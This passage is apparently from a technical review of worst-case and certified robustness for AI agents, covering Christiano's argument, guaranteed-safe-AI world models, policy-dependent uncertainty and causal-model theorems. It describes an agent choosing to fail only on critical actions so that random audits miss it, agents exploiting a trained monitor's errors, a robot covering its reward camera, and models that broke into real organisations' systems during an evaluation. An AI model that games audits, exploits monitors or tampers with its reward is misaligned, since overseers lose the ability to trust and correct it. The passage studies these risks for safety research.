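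A defence's record against old attacks is a poor guide to how it will perform against new ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against the same 432 attackers, which targeted observations, and identified the 5% that were strongest against each defence. These groups overlapped very little, so an evaluator has to tune the attack to the defence being tested.

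Tests can also rest on false assumptions. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), a misconfiguration gave internet access to models that had been told they had none, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

### Worst-case guarantees for advanced AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that good average performance isn't enough for powerful AI systems, because one failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. He wanted researchers to optimise worst-case performance, and he narrowed the task in two ways. The system may make ordinary mistakes, as long as it never applies its intelligence to doing something harmful, and an overseer considerably more capable than the system judges what counts as harmful.

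Christiano considered adversarial training, verification, and tools for inspecting a network's internal workings. To illustrate the limits of adversarial training, he supposed that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A search a thousand times as long would then find only about ten more failures. Far more situations arise in the real world than any training procedure can try, so some failures that the search missed will occur there.

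Verification avoids this problem because it covers every case at once, but it needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must never do. A published reply to Christiano argued that this requirement probably rules verification out, because a central difficulty in AI safety is that nobody can write down exactly what we want. "Never touch a wall" is enough for the drone, but a general assistant would need something like "never do anything that people would seriously regret", which no verifier can check as it stands.

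Christiano had anticipated the objection. He suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification, and verifying that a faster system never does anything this model would classify as catastrophic. According to the reply, verification usually requires evaluating the specification a huge number of times, which would take a great deal of computation with a model this slow. Christiano thought the amount of computation might be manageable if the required property was easy to satisfy compared with the task itself. He also accepted that using a learned model of the overseer shifts part of the problem to establishing that the model is right.

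### Writing down a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and coauthors, proposes to make every part of the guarantee explicit. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. A world model that leaves some quantities uncertain serves as a perturbation set. The proposal partly answers the reply to Christiano, because people can write and inspect a specification for a limited task, such as running a power grid, without defining everything they value.

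Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from the same year, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to models and not to the physical world. He thought that nobody has precise enough models or detailed enough measurements for a strong guarantee against the threats that matter most. Supporters can correctly reply that the model only has to include the real environment among its possibilities, not predict it exactly. But requiring a guarantee across a set wide enough to cover everything we don't know about, say, human biology might rule out every useful action. The approach is more convincing for tasks where engineers already trust their models.

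In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a publicly funded £59 million programme to build such tools. But the certificates for agents described earlier use far smaller world models than the proposal calls for. The closed-loop tools of 2026 handle control tasks with known equations, and Baheri and Wei's certificate for language-model agents describes a file system with a few true-or-false facts. These results are useful for narrow tasks, but they don't answer the critics' main objection.

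### Failures that the system can place

Guarantees based on learning theory usually allow a small failure rate ε. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes to prove statements of the form "with enough training and good enough data, the system behaves as specified with probability 1 − ε". Standard theory treats the remaining failures as random, but the team warns that a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose where they occur.

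Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 could cause a disaster, and its failure rate is guaranteed to be at most ε = 1 in 1,000. If failures are random, the expected number among the 100 critical actions is at most 0.1. But an agent that fails deliberately could fail on all 100 and on no others. Its overall failure rate would be 1 in 10,000, which is within the guarantee. An auditor who checked 3,000 actions at random would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

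Designers can respond by assuming that an adversary chooses where the failures occur, as in a budgeted set. UK AISI is considering a similar treatment of human error in debate, a training method in which an AI system has to defend its answers. This approach assumes that people answer some unknown fraction ε of the questions wrongly, and the procedure reports uncertainty if errors on any such subset of questions could reverse its conclusion. For the agent, the calculation shows that an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives no protection on the critical actions. The designer needs a separate guarantee for those actions, or a way to prevent the agent from recognising them.

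A monitor built from a neural network can have the same problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a system trained to satisfy a helper network will tend to find that network's errors. It rates this risk as high when the helper supplies the training reward, and lower when the helper only audits the finished system. These ratings are the authors' judgement, but they fit the Go results, where training against a fixed network reliably found its mistakes. A monitor's measured error rate is therefore most trustworthy when the agent has never trained against that monitor.

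### When the agent changes its own environment

So far the perturbation set has been the same for every policy. That is reasonable for weather, but a heavily loaded robot wears out its motor, and drivers adapt to a car that always gives way. In such cases the set depends on the policy, and the designer's problem becomes

max over π of [ min over P in U(π) of R(π, P) ]

Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips a day, and each trip over the two bridges loosens their planks slightly. With k crossings a day, each bridge's success probability can be as low as 0.9 − 0.002k. The designer measures the bridges while the robot crosses ten times a day, finds a lower limit of 0.88, and calculates a guarantee of 10 × 0.88² = 7.74 per crossing. This beats the detour's 6, so the robot starts making all 100 trips over the bridges. The lower limit then drops to 0.7 and the guarantee to 4.9.

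Measuring again doesn't solve the problem. With a lower limit of 0.7, the robot always takes the detour. People then repair the bridges, the lower limit returns to 0.9, and the robot goes back to crossing on every trip. A designer who models the wear can calculate the best plan, which is to cross 31 times a day. This guarantees a total of about 632, compared with 600 for taking the detour every time.

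The designer could instead use one fixed set large enough to cover the effects of every policy. Here that means a lower limit of 0.7 at all times, so the robot always takes the detour. The guarantee is valid, but the robot earns a lower return because it guards against damage it would never have caused. For an agent that can affect its surroundings in many ways, the combined set could be so large that the guarantee is of little use.

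### Why a guarantee doesn't stop reward tampering

The agent may also be able to affect the device that measures its reward. *The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay on a personal blog, describes this case by writing the measured reward as the intended reward plus an error:

measured reward = R(s, a) + ν(s, a)

In a robust MDP with uncertain rewards, an adversary chooses the reward error ν to hurt the agent, but an agent that tampers with its own reward chooses ν to benefit itself. Its policy also determines which errors are possible.

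A max-min objective doesn't discourage an agent from tampering with its reward measurement. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 10 a day for a clean floor, as measured by a camera whose reading may be off by 1 in either direction. Cleaning the floor guarantees a measured reward of at least 9. If the robot can cover the lens with a picture that reads as 100, doing so guarantees at least 99, so the max-min rule selects tampering. The certificate of 99 is correct because it bounds only the measured reward, not how clean the floor is.

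The designer could enlarge the set to include cases where the picture falls off and the reading drops to zero. The robot would then clean instead of tampering, but only because tampering is unreliable. A more capable robot that could secure the picture would have the same reason to tamper as before.

*The Hammer and the Nuke* proposes a different property, invariance, which means that the agent acts the same way whatever the state of the reward device. It argues that such an agent gains nothing by tampering, and that methods for certifying invariant policies are therefore more relevant to alignment than adversarial training. But a robot that always covers the lens, whatever the camera reads, is also invariant, and a search for the invariant policy with the highest measured reward would select that robot's policy. The essay also lists other problems, including how to decide which parts of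 the world belong to the reward device and how to handle an agent that rewrites its own policy.

Another approach, which the essay attributes to Tom Everitt, has the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. If that function refers to the floor rather than the camera's reading, a future with a dirty floor and a covered lens scores badly. This removes the incentive to cover the lens, but the designer must be able to write a reward function about the floor, so the specification problem returns.

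### What low regret over a broad set requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent needs a great deal of knowledge to do well over an extremely broad set of environments. Their theorem concerns regret rather than worst-case return. The knowledge requirement makes it harder for a designer to avoid checking set membership by broadening the set.

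"Robust agents learn causal world models" describes the environment as a network of variables in which some cause others, such as rain, river level and traffic. A shift changes one or more variables by a fixed rule, for example by forcing the river to be high, or mixes several such changes at random. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. If its regret is at most δ under every shift of this kind, then for almost all the decision tasks the paper considers, one can reconstruct from the agent's choices an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's errors are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

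The proof looks for the points where the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot must choose between a ferry that works only in high water and a ford that works only in low water, each worth 10 if it works. Let p be the natural probability of high water. Now suppose an engineer forces the water high with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. High water then has probability

q + (1 − q)p

An optimal robot switches from the ford to the ferry when this reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, we can work out from its choices alone that p = 0.2. If we repeat the test while making it rain and the switching point moves, we also learn how much rain affects the river. Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks, including variables that the agent never observes.

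Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Together, the two results limit what any training method can achieve. If the training data isn't enough to determine whether the river affects the traffic or the traffic follows something else, no algorithm can ensure low regret under all shifts in both. The designer has to run experiments, add assumptions or accept a smaller set of shifts. Robustness to fewer shifts probably requires only part of the causal model, as they expect, but they leave the details to future work.

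The theorem doesn't apply to max-min guarantees, which can require almost no knowledge. A robot that always takes a safe detour is guaranteed 6 whatever it has learned about bridges, and the coin-tossing agent in the three rooms is guaranteed 50 without learning anything about where it is. These agents may have high regret, because they earn the same 6 or 50 in environments where a better-informed agent would earn much more. As a set grows, a designer can easily keep a low guarantee, but can keep regret low only by giving the agent an increasingly complete causal model.

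The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This excludes ordinary MDPs and the cases of the worn bridges and the covered camera. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.
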